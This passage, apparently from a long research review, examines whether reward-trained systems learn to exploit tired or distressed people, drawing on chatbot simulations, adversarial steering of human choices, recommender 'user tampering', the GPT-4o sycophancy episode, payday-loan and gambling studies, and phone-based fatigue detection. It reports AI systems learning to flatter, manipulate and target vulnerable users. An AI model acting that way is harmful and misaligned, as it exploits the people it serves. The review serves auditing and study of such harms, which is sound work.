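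To test for reliance on impairment, the researchers would train a second chatbot on users who show the same signs of exhaustion but rate replies the same way whether exhausted or rested. If the second chatbot treated both messages in a pair alike, the difference in how the first treated them must have come from exhaustion's effect on the ratings. A further rating from each user the next morning would measure later regret. Testing for inducement would need longer conversations, in which a reply could keep Pedro up. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and their main results come from conversations of one or two turns.

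It is not obvious that such a chatbot would learn to target exhaustion. Suppose that endorsing a relapse gains 3 rating points from an exploitable user and loses 5 from anyone else. Endorsing it pays only when

3p > 5(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the user is exploitable, so p must be above 62.5%. If only 2% of users are exploitable, a cue has to be about 82 times as common among them as among the rest to raise p that far. A profile that calls the user gullible can manage that. If instead people are exhausted in 20% of conversations, a cue need only be about 7 times as common when they are exhausted. Passing states may therefore be easier to exploit than rare traits, since more people are in them at any given time. But a typing error is a much weaker cue than a written description of someone's character, and the chatbot might never become sure enough for the harmful reply to pay.

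A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), provides some of the tools needed. It uses an advice setting and a political one like those of Williams and colleagues, and finds that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour depending on how the setting is designed. The researchers used one model to score how much each message in the advice setting seemed to seek validation, and Claude Sonnet to rewrite messages so that the user sounded more decided. The same method could produce tired and rested versions of one request. The existing rewrites change how open to advice a user sounds, which is closer to a passing state than gullibility is, but they do not track one person as their condition changes.

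### Steering real people

All the users so far were language models, and a strategy that works on them might fail on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested learned strategies on people. For each of three simple tasks, they recorded volunteers doing the task and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second network whose reward depended on steering the first. Finally, they let the adversary set the conditions of the task for new volunteers.

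| Task | People who supplied training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | Made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the trials came in random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 against a profit-seeking adversary, 155 against a fair one | The profit-seeking adversary earned more than random repayments did, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

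In the first task, the adversary selected which squares would give a reward before each of the person's choices, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It put rewards on its target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. It timed its actions to a passing tendency in each individual, although nothing suggests that the tendency was an impairment.

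The key-pressing task comes closer. People had to press the space bar in 90% of its 350 trials and hold back in the rest. The adversary could change the order of the trials but not the number of each kind. It shifted the rare hold-back trials towards the end of the session, where people in the training data had made more errors on them. It received only the trial number and a count of the trials so far, and nothing about the individual, so it resembles a betting engine with access only to the clock. It caused 2.2 extra errors per person, an increase of about 23%. Dezfouli and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and people may have made more errors late in the session because they were bored or had got used to pressing. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, also presents an attack that works through timing.

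In the trust game, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and decided how much to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It had learned to build trust and then profit from it. Inducing a state of diminished capacity in order to exploit it follows the same pattern, but trusting someone who has treated you well is not an impairment.

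These experiments show that an optimizer can learn weaknesses in human choice from ordinary records of behaviour and then exploit them in new people. They do not show that a commercial system would do so by accident, since the researchers rewarded the adversaries for steering people or, in the trust game, for taking their money. The stakes were also small, as participants received 40 cents plus, in two of the tasks, a cent for each reward or unit they earned.

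The square-choosing task also shows how much an adversary's success depends on the simulated people it trains against. One adversary trained against a network that imitated people, and got its target chosen 76.4% of the time by that network and 70% of the time by real people. Another trained against a standard learning algorithm instead, and reached only 58.1% against the same network. If a simulation gets human behaviour wrong, the strategies learned in it may be a poor guide to what would work on customers.

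*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured both the model's tendency to use manipulative cues and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, and they introduced real stakes to see whether the model affected decisions. The experiments did not involve training the model, so they cannot show what a chatbot would learn from the reactions of people who were tired or upset. An auditor could still use the same measures and ask participants about their current state before each conversation.

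### Telling induced change from natural change

An experiment on inducement has to establish how people would have changed without the optimizer. A customer gets more tired as the night goes on whether or not a betting app messages her. Researchers who study recommenders have the same problem with opinions and tastes, and have proposed two ways to address it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, compare the recommender with one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change users' preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real one exploits "user tampering". This tests what the system learned, which goes further than finding a control incentive in a diagram.

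In one simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Whenever she sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the articles finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her articles from the opposing side, and for the rest of the session it showed her articles from her own. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, but not on centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

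Kasirzadeh and Evans infer tampering from the second stage, because a left-wing user rarely clicks on right-wing articles, so they are worth showing only for their later effect. But they wrote that effect into the simulation. They took the idea from research on social media and simplified it heavily, so the result shows what a recommender can learn if people polarise in this way. Tampering got only about as many clicks as a crude rule that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Even so, the training settled on tampering every time they repeated it.

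Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a different baseline, the natural shift, which is how users' tastes would have developed if the recommendations had been random. To estimate it, they train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers each user's changing tastes from those choices and then simulates how the tastes would develop under a new recommender before it is deployed.

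They tried this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. These users mostly choose items that match their tastes, and their tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to serve well. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could raise engagement by pushing users towards those tastes. They compared three recommenders: one that maximised immediate engagement, one that maximised engagement over the whole session, and one that maximised whole-session engagement with a penalty for unnatural shifts in taste. The table gives engagement, measured by the tastes users ended up with, and scores for the same items measured by the tastes users started with and by those they would have developed naturally.

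| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole session, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The whole-session recommender achieved the highest engagement, but its recommendations were worth nothing when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and led to recommendations that users would have valued under any of the three measures. The ranking also held when Carroll and colleagues used only their model's estimates of users' tastes, as a company would have to. They warn that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that their method assumes a known rule for how tastes lead to choices. An impaired state breaks that kind of rule, because a tired person may choose differently while her tastes stay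 the same.

Both methods could help an auditor who suspects a betting app of keeping customers awake. Following Kasirzadeh and Evans, she would retrain the engine in a simulation where messages cannot affect how tired anyone is, and see whether the free bets at 11 p.m. disappear. Following Carroll and colleagues, she would compare customers' tiredness under the engine with their tiredness under a baseline. Sending no messages would be a better baseline than sending random ones, which would also keep people up. Neither method would catch an engine that merely times its offers for when customers are already tired, because it would still send them at 1 a.m. even if messages could not affect sleep. The auditor would need the test for reliance on impairment to detect that.

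### Training on real users' feedback

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

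OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

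Offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. This supports Williams and colleagues' finding in simulation that training on ratings can make a chatbot encourage people's worst impulses while the usual measurements still look good.

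As far as anyone has reported, this was not a case of targeting. OpenAI's account describes a general change in the model and does not compare its replies to distressed users with its replies to others. A general change is also much easier to notice than a targeted one. Suppose an update had affected only the 2% of users who were distressed, and had raised their thumbs-up rate from 10% to 60%. The average across all users would have risen by one percentage point, which the company would probably have counted as a modest success.

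Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known incidents in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm took place on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. The replies in one of those incidents resemble the ones the researchers' own chatbots learned to give. Training on user feedback may have contributed to these incidents, but few companies disclose how they train their models, and a chatbot can give terrible advice for many other reasons.

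*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports the largest controlled test on real users. The researchers trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, which users could leave on its messages, and randomly assigned users to an ordinary version, a moderately trained one or an aggressively trained one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The chatbot received more Love reactions as the training gave them more weight. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which the researchers discovered by reading its replies. They compared the versions by their overall rate of reactions, which can't show whether the chatbot had learned to behave differently with people who were lonely or exhausted. Testing that would require some record of which users were in those states at the time.

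## What loan and gambling studies show about timing

The betting app's engine will target exhausted customers only if that brings in more deposits. Field studies are the better guide to whether it does, which simulations cannot show because whoever writes them decides how exhaustion affects the simulated users. Economists have studied when people take out expensive loans, and gambling researchers have studied whether messages from betting companies make people bet more.

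People may choose differently in an impaired state without being any easier to influence. Suppose 10% of exhausted customers deposit without a message and 11% with one, while 3% of rested customers deposit without a message and 6% with one. Exhausted customers deposit more in both cases, but a message raises their rate by only one percentage point, compared with three for rested customers. An engine that measures uplift, the increase a message causes, would write to the rested customers. An engine that counts deposits after its messages would write to the exhausted ones, because 11% is more than 6%, even though most of those deposits would have happened anyway.

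Evidence that people borrow or bet more at certain moments is therefore a reason to worry about a crude engine. An auditor of an engine that measures uplift would need evidence that messages have more effect at those moments, and there is much less of that evidence.

### Borrowing over the pay cycle

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, usually for a flat fee. In *Liquidity Constraints and Budgeting Mistakes*, Leary and Wang (2016) studied these loans among Americans living on Social Security benefits, which averaged $962 a month. The average loan was $305 for three weeks with a $47 fee, or about 270% a year.

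Social Security pays many recipients on the second, third or fourth Wednesday of the month, depending on whether they were born in the first ten days of a month, the next ten, or later. Someone born on the 9th is presumably no better at budgeting than someone born on the 12th, so a difference in their borrowing probably comes from their different pay dates. Payments also have to last 28 days in some months and 35 in others. Leary and Wang used 2010 to 2012 records from the shops of several large lenders. They counted only loans to people who had gone at least one pay cycle without borrowing, which gave them several hundred thousand loans.

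Leary and Wang found that borrowing was highest just after payday and fell by 47% over the pay cycle. If people borrowed because their money had run out, it should have risen instead. They suggest that people put off bills when money is short, expect the next payment to cover everything, and borrow when it doesn't. People also borrowed 38% more per day in the 35-day pay periods, with increases on almost every day, not just in the extra week. The government publishes the payment dates well in advance, so this looks like a failure to plan. People paid on the fourth Wednesday, shortly before rent and other bills tend to fall due, borrowed 3% less than those paid on the second Wednesday, but the difference was only marginally significant. Among the poorest third of borrowers, it was 10%.

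*When Is It Hard to Make Ends Meet?* (Baugh, Leary and Wang, 2017), a later version of the study, offers a simpler explanation for the rush to borrow after payday. A flat fee buys more days of credit if the borrower takes the loan early, so early borrowing may be sensible. Baugh, Leary and Wang also added bank records by following 33,825 households that had linked their accounts to a budgeting service, which let them compare loans with overdrafts and bounced checks.

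| Type of shortfall | Share of people affected on an average day | Increase in daily risk in 35-day periods | Trend between paydays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft | 0.7% | 5% | Rises |
| Bounced check | 0.2% | 3% | Rises |
| Online payday loan | 0.01% | 16% | Falls |
| Payday loan from a shop | 0.05% | 31% | Falls |

Overdrafts and bounced checks become more common late in the pay cycle, as one would expect when money runs out. *Effects of Income Payment Timing on Financial Shortfalls* likewise found that Social Security recipients become more likely to fall short as the cycle goes on. People seem to borrow early in the cycle and overdraw late in it, but we cannot tell from transaction records alone how much of this they intend.

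A lender's engine trained on such data could easily learn to advertise just after payday. The timing of payments and bills could produce this pattern even if every borrower were rested and calm, so the pattern alone wouldn't show that the engine had found people at a weak moment. Neither study recorded what the lenders sent to customers or how the customers felt. Because neither the lender nor the borrower chooses the payment dates, an auditor could still use them as an outside shock when examining a lender's own logs.

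### Short of money or short of self-control

Someone with an empty bank account may take an expensive loan after thinking carefully. An auditor would need to know that being short of money also makes people think or choose worse before calling the loan a sign of impairment.

*Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) tested whether people make decisions differently before and after payday. The study randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 to an online survey that opened either about a week before payday or a day after it. The two groups differed, as intended, in their cash and spending, but they did not differ in their performance on cognitive tests, their willingness to take risks or the consistency of their choices.

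The groups did differ on one task, which asked people to divide $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. Those waiting for payday gave more weight to getting money immediately. That could mean they had weaker self-control or that they needed cash. To separate the two, Carvalho and colleagues also asked people to choose between a shorter survey due within five days and a half-hour survey due within 35 days. An impatient person should put off the work even if it means doing more of it, but a shortage of cash gives no reason to. The groups chose alike on this task, and the researchers concluded that the shortage of cash explained the difference over money.

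Carvalho and colleagues included the effort task in the smaller of their two studies, where about 30% of the people assigned to the early survey started it after payday. The task could therefore have missed a modest loss of self-control. The tests of thinking are firmer evidence because the researchers repeated them in the larger study, where 98% of the early group answered on time.

Some of the researchers who developed the theory that scarcity reduces mental capacity disagree. In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues reanalysed the larger study and argued that a week before payday is too early to find the effect, particularly for people paid fortnightly, who were last paid only a week earlier. On the Stroop test, which measures how well people suppress a distracting response, those tested no more than three days before payday scored 4.8% lower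 than those surveyed after payday.

This comparison gives up much of the benefit of random assignment. People were randomly assigned to receive the early survey, but they chose when to answer it, and those who waited until the last few days may have differed in other ways. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this and found some measurable differences between the groups. Adjusting for those differences made the effect smaller. The result also depends on which measure of performance they use and whether they date a survey by its start or its completion. The original finding of no average difference is therefore more secure than the reanalysis, although a brief dip just before payday remains possible.

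Even if people's judgement does dip before payday, the dip doesn't coincide with payday borrowing, which peaks just after the money arrives. It coincides more closely with overdrafts, but those often happen because a bank processes a payment set up earlier, with no decision made at the time. An auditor should not treat "three days before payday" as a label for impaired judgement.

### Extra time to repay

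A different test is to give borrowers more time and see whether they use it. Carter, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Repay or Time to Delay?*, studied a Texas rule that did this almost by accident. Payday loans there had to last at least seven days and fell due on a payday. A borrower with a two-week pay cycle who took out a loan seven days before payday got a seven-day loan. One who borrowed six days before payday got a 20-day loan, with an extra payday before it was due. The fee was 18% of the loan in both cases.

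Carter and colleagues compared 15,491 loans that one large lender made on either side of this line between 2001 and 2004. Borrowers don't seem to have known about the rule. There was no rush to borrow six days before payday, and the two groups had similar incomes, credit scores and bank balances.

On the first due date, both groups repaid a little under a third of what they owed, even though borrowers with the extra payday should have been able to put some of it towards the loan. The results rule out an increase in repayment of more than about $3 on a typical loan of $300. The longer term helped slightly over all renewals combined. Borrowers renewed about 0.35 fewer times, compared with an average of about three, and paid about $17 less in fees, compared with an average of $209.

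Lack of money alone does not easily explain this pattern. Carter and colleagues tried adding unstable incomes, sudden expenses and expected windfalls to a standard economic model, and none reproduced it. The pattern fits better with borrowers who put off saving until the deadline is close, forget about the loan until then, or repay a habitual amount each time. The data cannot separate these explanations.

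The Texas study's measures all describe fairly lasting habits. A borrower who always leaves saving to the last minute will do so whether she is rested or exhausted. The study is therefore good evidence that self-control or inattention matters in this market, but it doesn't identify particular moments that a learned optimizer could target.

### How well borrowers know themselves

Borrowers who keep putting off repayment may still know how long they will be in debt. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, checked this with 1,205 people who were taking out payday loans at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019. They asked each person to estimate the chance of taking out another payday loan in the next eight weeks, then tracked actual borrowing in a state-wide loan database.

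On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70%, and 74% of the control group did so. People who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, guessed 20 points too low, while the others were right on average. Allcott and colleagues also surveyed academics and other experts, who had expected borrowers to be off by 30 points.

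A borrower can accurately predict that she will borrow again and still be unhappy about it. To find out whether people wanted to change, Allcott and colleagues offered some borrowers $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks and measured how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Suppose a borrower expects a 70% chance of borrowing again without the reward and a 50% chance with it. If she is content with her future choices, the reward should be worth about $40 to her, which is the $100 minus roughly $60 for the loans that she gives up or that now cost her $100 more. If she values it at more than $40, she is probably willing to pay for the pressure not to borrow.

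Borrowers valued the reward about 30% more than this kind of calculation implies, even though most people would value it less because it was uncertain. More than half said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt. Allcott and colleagues therefore describe borrowers who mostly know they will borrow again and wish they wouldn't.

This makes later regret weaker evidence of deception. An experienced borrower may regret a loan she correctly predicted she would take, and a lender could profit from her weakness without hiding anything. It also makes simple remedies less attractive. In Allcott and colleagues' model, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing help them under some assumptions.

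The study does not show whether people forecast less accurately when they are tired or upset. Each borrower answered only once, at the counter, and an average forecast close to the truth can hide large individual errors in both directions. To detect the effect of a temporary state, the researchers would have had to question the same person on several occasions and record her condition each time.

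### Slower loans

Delaying the delivery of a loan tests more directly whether the timing of a request matters. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied a digital lender in Mexico. Its loans were worth about $75 to $150 and ran for 7 to 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Research Links Quick Access to Digital Loans to Higher Default Rates*. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off that determines their treatment. Increasing the delivery time from ten hours to twenty reduced the likelihood of default by 21%.

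Some borrowers may have been acting on an urge that would have faded by the next day. With a longer wait, a borrower may lose interest in whatever she meant to buy and still have the money when the loan falls due. But the wait could also give her time to find another way to pay an urgent bill, which would have nothing to do with impulse. The finding shows that a matter of hours can change how a loan turns out, but it doesn't establish the reason. Default is also a poor measure of regret, since a person can repay a loan on time and still wish she had never taken it.

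Burlando and colleagues suggest that lenders could earn more by slowing down selected loans. If so, a learned optimizer's treatment of impulsive applicants would depend heavily on its reward. An optimizer rewarded for loans issued within the hour would learn to pay out while the applicant still wanted the money, whereas one rewarded for money repaid might learn to make the applicant wait until morning.

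### Betting with fewer messages

*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) varied what companies sent to their customers, which none of the loan studies did. The researchers believe it is the first field experiment on direct messages from betting companies. They recruited Australians who regularly bet on sports or races and said they were willing to stop receiving such messages. They randomly assigned some to unsubscribe from the emails, texts, app notifications and calls of every operator they had an account with, and to send proof. The control group kept receiving messages. Over two weeks in August 2023, a busy period for Australian sport and racing, both groups answered a survey every 48 hours about their betting and any harm it had caused, such as feeling distressed.

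| Outcome | Control group (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Spending over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

These are large effects for a change that costs nothing, but the experiment has a serious weakness. Rockloff and colleagues dropped 151 people, about 60% of those assigned to opt out, who did not send the required proof. Unsubscribing from every operator and collecting screenshots takes organisation and some determination to cut down, so the 96 who managed it might have bet less anyway. The control group faced no such requirement. Comparing everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they followed the instructions, would have avoided this problem.

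This selection could account for a good part of the difference in spending, but probably not all of it. If opting out had no effect, the 96 people who stayed would have spent $113 each anyway. The 151 who were dropped would then have had to spend about $231 each, twice as much, for everyone assigned to opt out to match the control group's average of about $186. There is little sign of such a gap in the baseline survey. The opt-out group was less likely than the control group to bet on races at least weekly (59% compared with 70%), but more likely to bet on sports that often (68% compared with 59%).

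There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had not registered a plan for the analysis, and they call it exploratory. Participants reported their own betting. They also knew whether they had unsubscribed, and knowing this may have prompted some to take a break. The survey did not cover casino games, slot machines or lotteries, so participants may have moved some of their spending to those. And because everyone had agreed in principle to opt out, the results may not apply to customers who like receiving offers.

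The most useful result on timing is that betting followed the same pattern in both groups, rising at weekends and around major fixtures. Rockloff and colleagues conclude that marketing amplifies people's existing betting rhythms rather than creating new ones. However, each survey covered 48 hours, so the researchers could not tell whether marketing had moved bets from the afternoon to 2 a.m.

Amplification alone could still lead an engine to favor certain times. Suppose a customer who receives messages spends $40 over a weekend and $15 over two weekdays, and that messages account for 39% of her spending at both times. They add about $16 at the weekend and $6 on the weekdays. An engine with a limited number of messages would send them at the weekend, even though they raise her spending by the same proportion on weekdays. The same would be true of late nights if she did most of her betting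 then. This is another innocent cause of a pattern that an auditor might mistake for reliance on impairment.

Rockloff and colleagues also tried to measure impulsive betting. They compared what people planned to spend with what they spent, and asked them how much of their spending was on impulse. These were the study's closest measures of impaired choice, but both were too unreliable to use.

### Diaries and unplanned bets

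Diary studies, which question people repeatedly over days or weeks, can follow smaller changes than a comparison of two-week totals. Russell and colleagues (2018) surveyed Australian race and sports bettors during a week of important sporting events and asked them to forward the emails and texts they received from operators. *What is the impact of sports-related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, reports that direct messages in that study were associated with higher intended and actual spending. The link with actual spending was strongest for texts, perhaps because people respond to them faster than to emails.

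Collecting the messages themselves was better than asking people what they remembered, although sports bettors forwarded only a small share of theirs. A bigger problem is that the messages were not randomly assigned. Operators have good reason to send more of them before a big match, when people would bet more anyway. The analysis adjusted for some people betting more than others, but that does not remove the effect of the match.

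In a larger diary study, Browne and colleagues (2019) gave 597 Australian bettors up to 15 short surveys over three separate weeks, asking about bets they had not meant to place. Guillou-Landreat, Gallopel-Morvan and colleagues (2021) report in *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet* that race bettors who received offers by direct message were more likely to bet when they had not intended to. Among sports bettors, unintended betting was associated with exposure to gambling websites and apps. Unintended betting is a closer measure of impaired choice than total spending, because it compares what a person did with her own plan. But people also change their plans for good reasons, such as a late change to a team, and a customer may open the app and see the offer because she was already tempted.

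Surveys that rely on memory have produced odder results. Hing and colleagues (2018) questioned 1,813 sports bettors and found that those who took up more offers placed more impulsive bets during matches, while those who reported seeing more advertising placed fewer. The researchers suspected that heavier gamblers had stopped noticing the adverts. If so, gamblers' own accounts of what influenced them may be least reliable among the heavier gamblers, who concern an auditor most.

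McGrane and colleagues also found seven studies suggesting that advertising has more effect on people at high risk of gambling problems. Most of that evidence is self-reported, and it compares different groups of customers. It supports concern about operators that target lasting traits, but it does not show that the same customer is easier to influence when their capacity is temporarily diminished.

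The interviews that Rockloff and colleagues cite come nearer to such a comparison. Gamblers described offers as appealing while they were gambling, but as aggressive and triggering when they were trying to cut down or stop. The same kind of message can therefore affect people quite differently at different times in their lives. People trying to stop are not necessarily impaired, but many of them will have periods of craving. An engine that records them only as lapsed customers with a history of large deposits might learn that free bets work very well on them. The interviews cannot show how often free bets work in such cases, because the researchers did not match what people said to records of messages and bets.

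### Whether anyone or anything learned the timing

All of this research concerns how people behave and how marketing affects them in general, and none of it shows that an algorithm learned when to approach them. In the loan studies, the timing came from a government payment calendar, a Texas law, the opening date of a survey and the speed of a lender's payments. The researchers could infer cause and effect because no company had chosen the timing to suit the customer.

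Betting companies chose when to send the messages in the gambling studies. ACMA has found that licensed Australian operators use AI to tailor promotions, so learned systems may have picked some of the messages that Rockloff and colleagues' control group received. But the experiment compared people who got more messages with people who got fewer, so its result does not show whether a learned system timed the messages or a marketing manager scheduled them all by hand before the weekend's matches. Russell and colleagues collected some of the messages but did not have the operators' rules for sending them.

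Rockloff and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that messages raise betting on average. The argument about the betting app's engine requires that messages raise betting more when the customer is exhausted, and their evidence does not show that. The surveys that came closest asked about bets, spending and plans, but did not compare the effect of a message on tired and rested evenings.

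## Recognising fatigue, distress and impulsivity in usage data

To find out whether messages work better on tired customers than on rested ones, an auditor has to know who was tired and when. The betting app's logs don't record this, so she needs a proxy that is independent of the engine. If the engine computes a "receptiveness" score and she treats high scores as signs of impairment, she will only confirm that the engine acts on its own score. The engine's messages can also distort the proxy. A customer whom the app woke at 1 a.m. will look tired in any record made after the message, so the auditor should measure the customer's state before the message arrives.

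### Hour of day and time awake

Time of day is the easiest measure to get, and on average it tracks alertness. In *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing*, Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues (2017) matched 75 million keystrokes and clicks on Bing with 3 million nights of sleep recorded by the wristbands of 31,793 Americans. People were slowest at around 4 a.m., when most would normally be asleep. Average keystroke time varied by 31% over the day, close to the variation in laboratory tests of simple tasks.

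However, people who usually went to bed early were slowest at about 4 a.m., while those who usually went to bed late were slowest at 6 or 7 a.m. Time of day also cannot distinguish fatigue from leisure.

Time awake is a better indicator of fatigue than the hour of day, because one customer who is online at 1 a.m. may have been up for five hours and another for nineteen. Althoff and colleagues separated the two effects by modelling each keystroke time as a sum of contributions from the key pressed, the hour, the time since waking and the length of the previous night's sleep. Keystroke time varied by 18% with the hour, 19% with time awake and only 5% with length of sleep. People typed faster during their first two hours awake, then gradually slowed until about the sixteenth hour. However, measuring time awake requires a record of when the customer woke up, which usually means persuading her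 to wear a tracker.

### Slower typing and clicking

Typing speed can be measured without a tracker, and it falls after lost sleep. In the Bing data, people who spent less than six hours in bed two nights in a row typed 4.8% slower over the next day than people who had two longer nights. On average they took six days to recover, partly because they went on to have more short nights. After a single short night, people typed 1.2% slower.

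Althoff and colleagues averaged over millions of keystrokes and did not try to tell from one person's typing whether she had slept badly. That would be difficult, since a 4.8% slowdown adds only about a hundredth of a second to each keystroke. Clicks are no easier to interpret, because the time people take to choose a search result also depends on what they are looking for. They took about two seconds longer when they were looking for information than when they wanted a particular website, a difference about as large as the whole effect of the time of day.

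The Bing study left out phones, which most betting customers would be using. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, studied the iPhone typing of 366 trainee doctors in the United States over two months. Typing speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.1 standard deviations above the person's own average, and fell to 0.1 below it by 15.3 hours. The timing fits earlier laboratory research using the psychomotor vigilance test, a standard reaction-time test, which found that people's attention begins to lapse more often after 15.8 hours awake.

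But the effect is small. If typing speeds follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations means that a session at 15.3 hours is slower than one at 7.5 hours only about 56% of the time. Even at the daily peak, more than 40% of sessions were noticeably slower than the person's average, perhaps because they were writing a difficult email. Deletions, a rough measure of typing errors, hardly changed with time awake. The imaginary betting app described earlier, which could recognise impairment from mistyping nine times in ten, is far more accurate than this evidence supports.

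Fang and colleagues did not give their doctors the vigilance test, but *Cognitive performance measurements and the impact of sleep quality* reports, from a case study, that the test correlates significantly with both typing speed and error rates. *Keying Into Cognition* used everyday phone typing to estimate processing speed and executive function (the ability to control one's own thinking and actions) in people with mood disorders. Executive function is closer than processing speed to what an auditor cares about, though people with mood disorders may type differently from other customers.

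Comparing each customer with her own usual pattern should help. *Sparse Longitudinal Functional Principal Component Analysis for Episodic Ambulatory Behavioral Assessments* (Pai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the doctors' data and found that typing speed rose and fell differently from person to person, and from day to day in the same person. But the doctors had a median of only three typing sessions a day, which provides little evidence about any particular night.

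### Mood and stress

Phones do slightly better at detecting stress, at least in people whose data the model has already seen. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) uses data collected from the Android phones and Fitbits of 282 students at a Korean university between 2020 and 2022. The students rated their mood and stress several times a day, and the researchers trained models to predict from the sensor data whether each rating would be high or low. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-stress moment above a randomly chosen low-stress one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

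| Best models tested on | Stress | Energy | Pleasantness of mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later data from the same students | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Other students in the same year | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Students in a different year | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The last two rows apply to an auditor who buys or builds a detector and uses it on a betting company's customers. In the final year, Zhang and colleagues also asked about eight specific feelings. Anger was the easiest to predict, at 0.67 for students already in the data, and depression was the hardest, at 0.55.

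Weilnhammer, Ortega and Whitney (2025), in *Human-computer interactions predict mental health*, used only the way people move a cursor or touch a screen, which any app could record. They trained a model on 20,000 recordings from 9,000 people who had also filled in mental health questionnaires. It separated more distressed people from less distressed ones with a score of about 0.57 on the same scale. When the model tracked one person over weeks, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 if it had an earlier questionnaire from that person, and 0.15 if it did not. People who report an unusually bad day tend to report a better one next time, so the earlier answers probably explain much of the higher correlation.

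The model did better on group averages, where individual errors partly cancel out. It recovered the gradual rise in distress over the day even though it had no access to the time. This is encouraging for auditors, who need to compare groups of sessions rather than diagnose individuals. However, averaging does not remove errors that all run in the same direction.

Simple measures of phone use may not indicate mood. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025) measured how intensely people smiled while using their phones, and the results correlated strongly with national polls. Neither screen time nor how often people unlocked their phones was associated with smiling.

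*Engagement, Exposure, Exploitation* (Saucedo-Martinez, 2026), an undergraduate honours thesis at Stanford, gives another reason for caution. It studied 217 American adults whose phones took a screenshot every five seconds of use. Those with chronically high distress spent less time in an app before switching to another, so an auditor who treated long sessions as a sign of distress could easily mistake less distressed people for more distressed ones. The thesis cannot show how people use their phones during a single hour of distress, because the surveys came only once a fortnight and changes in the same person's distress had almost no association with session length.

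### Repeat deposits and distressed messages

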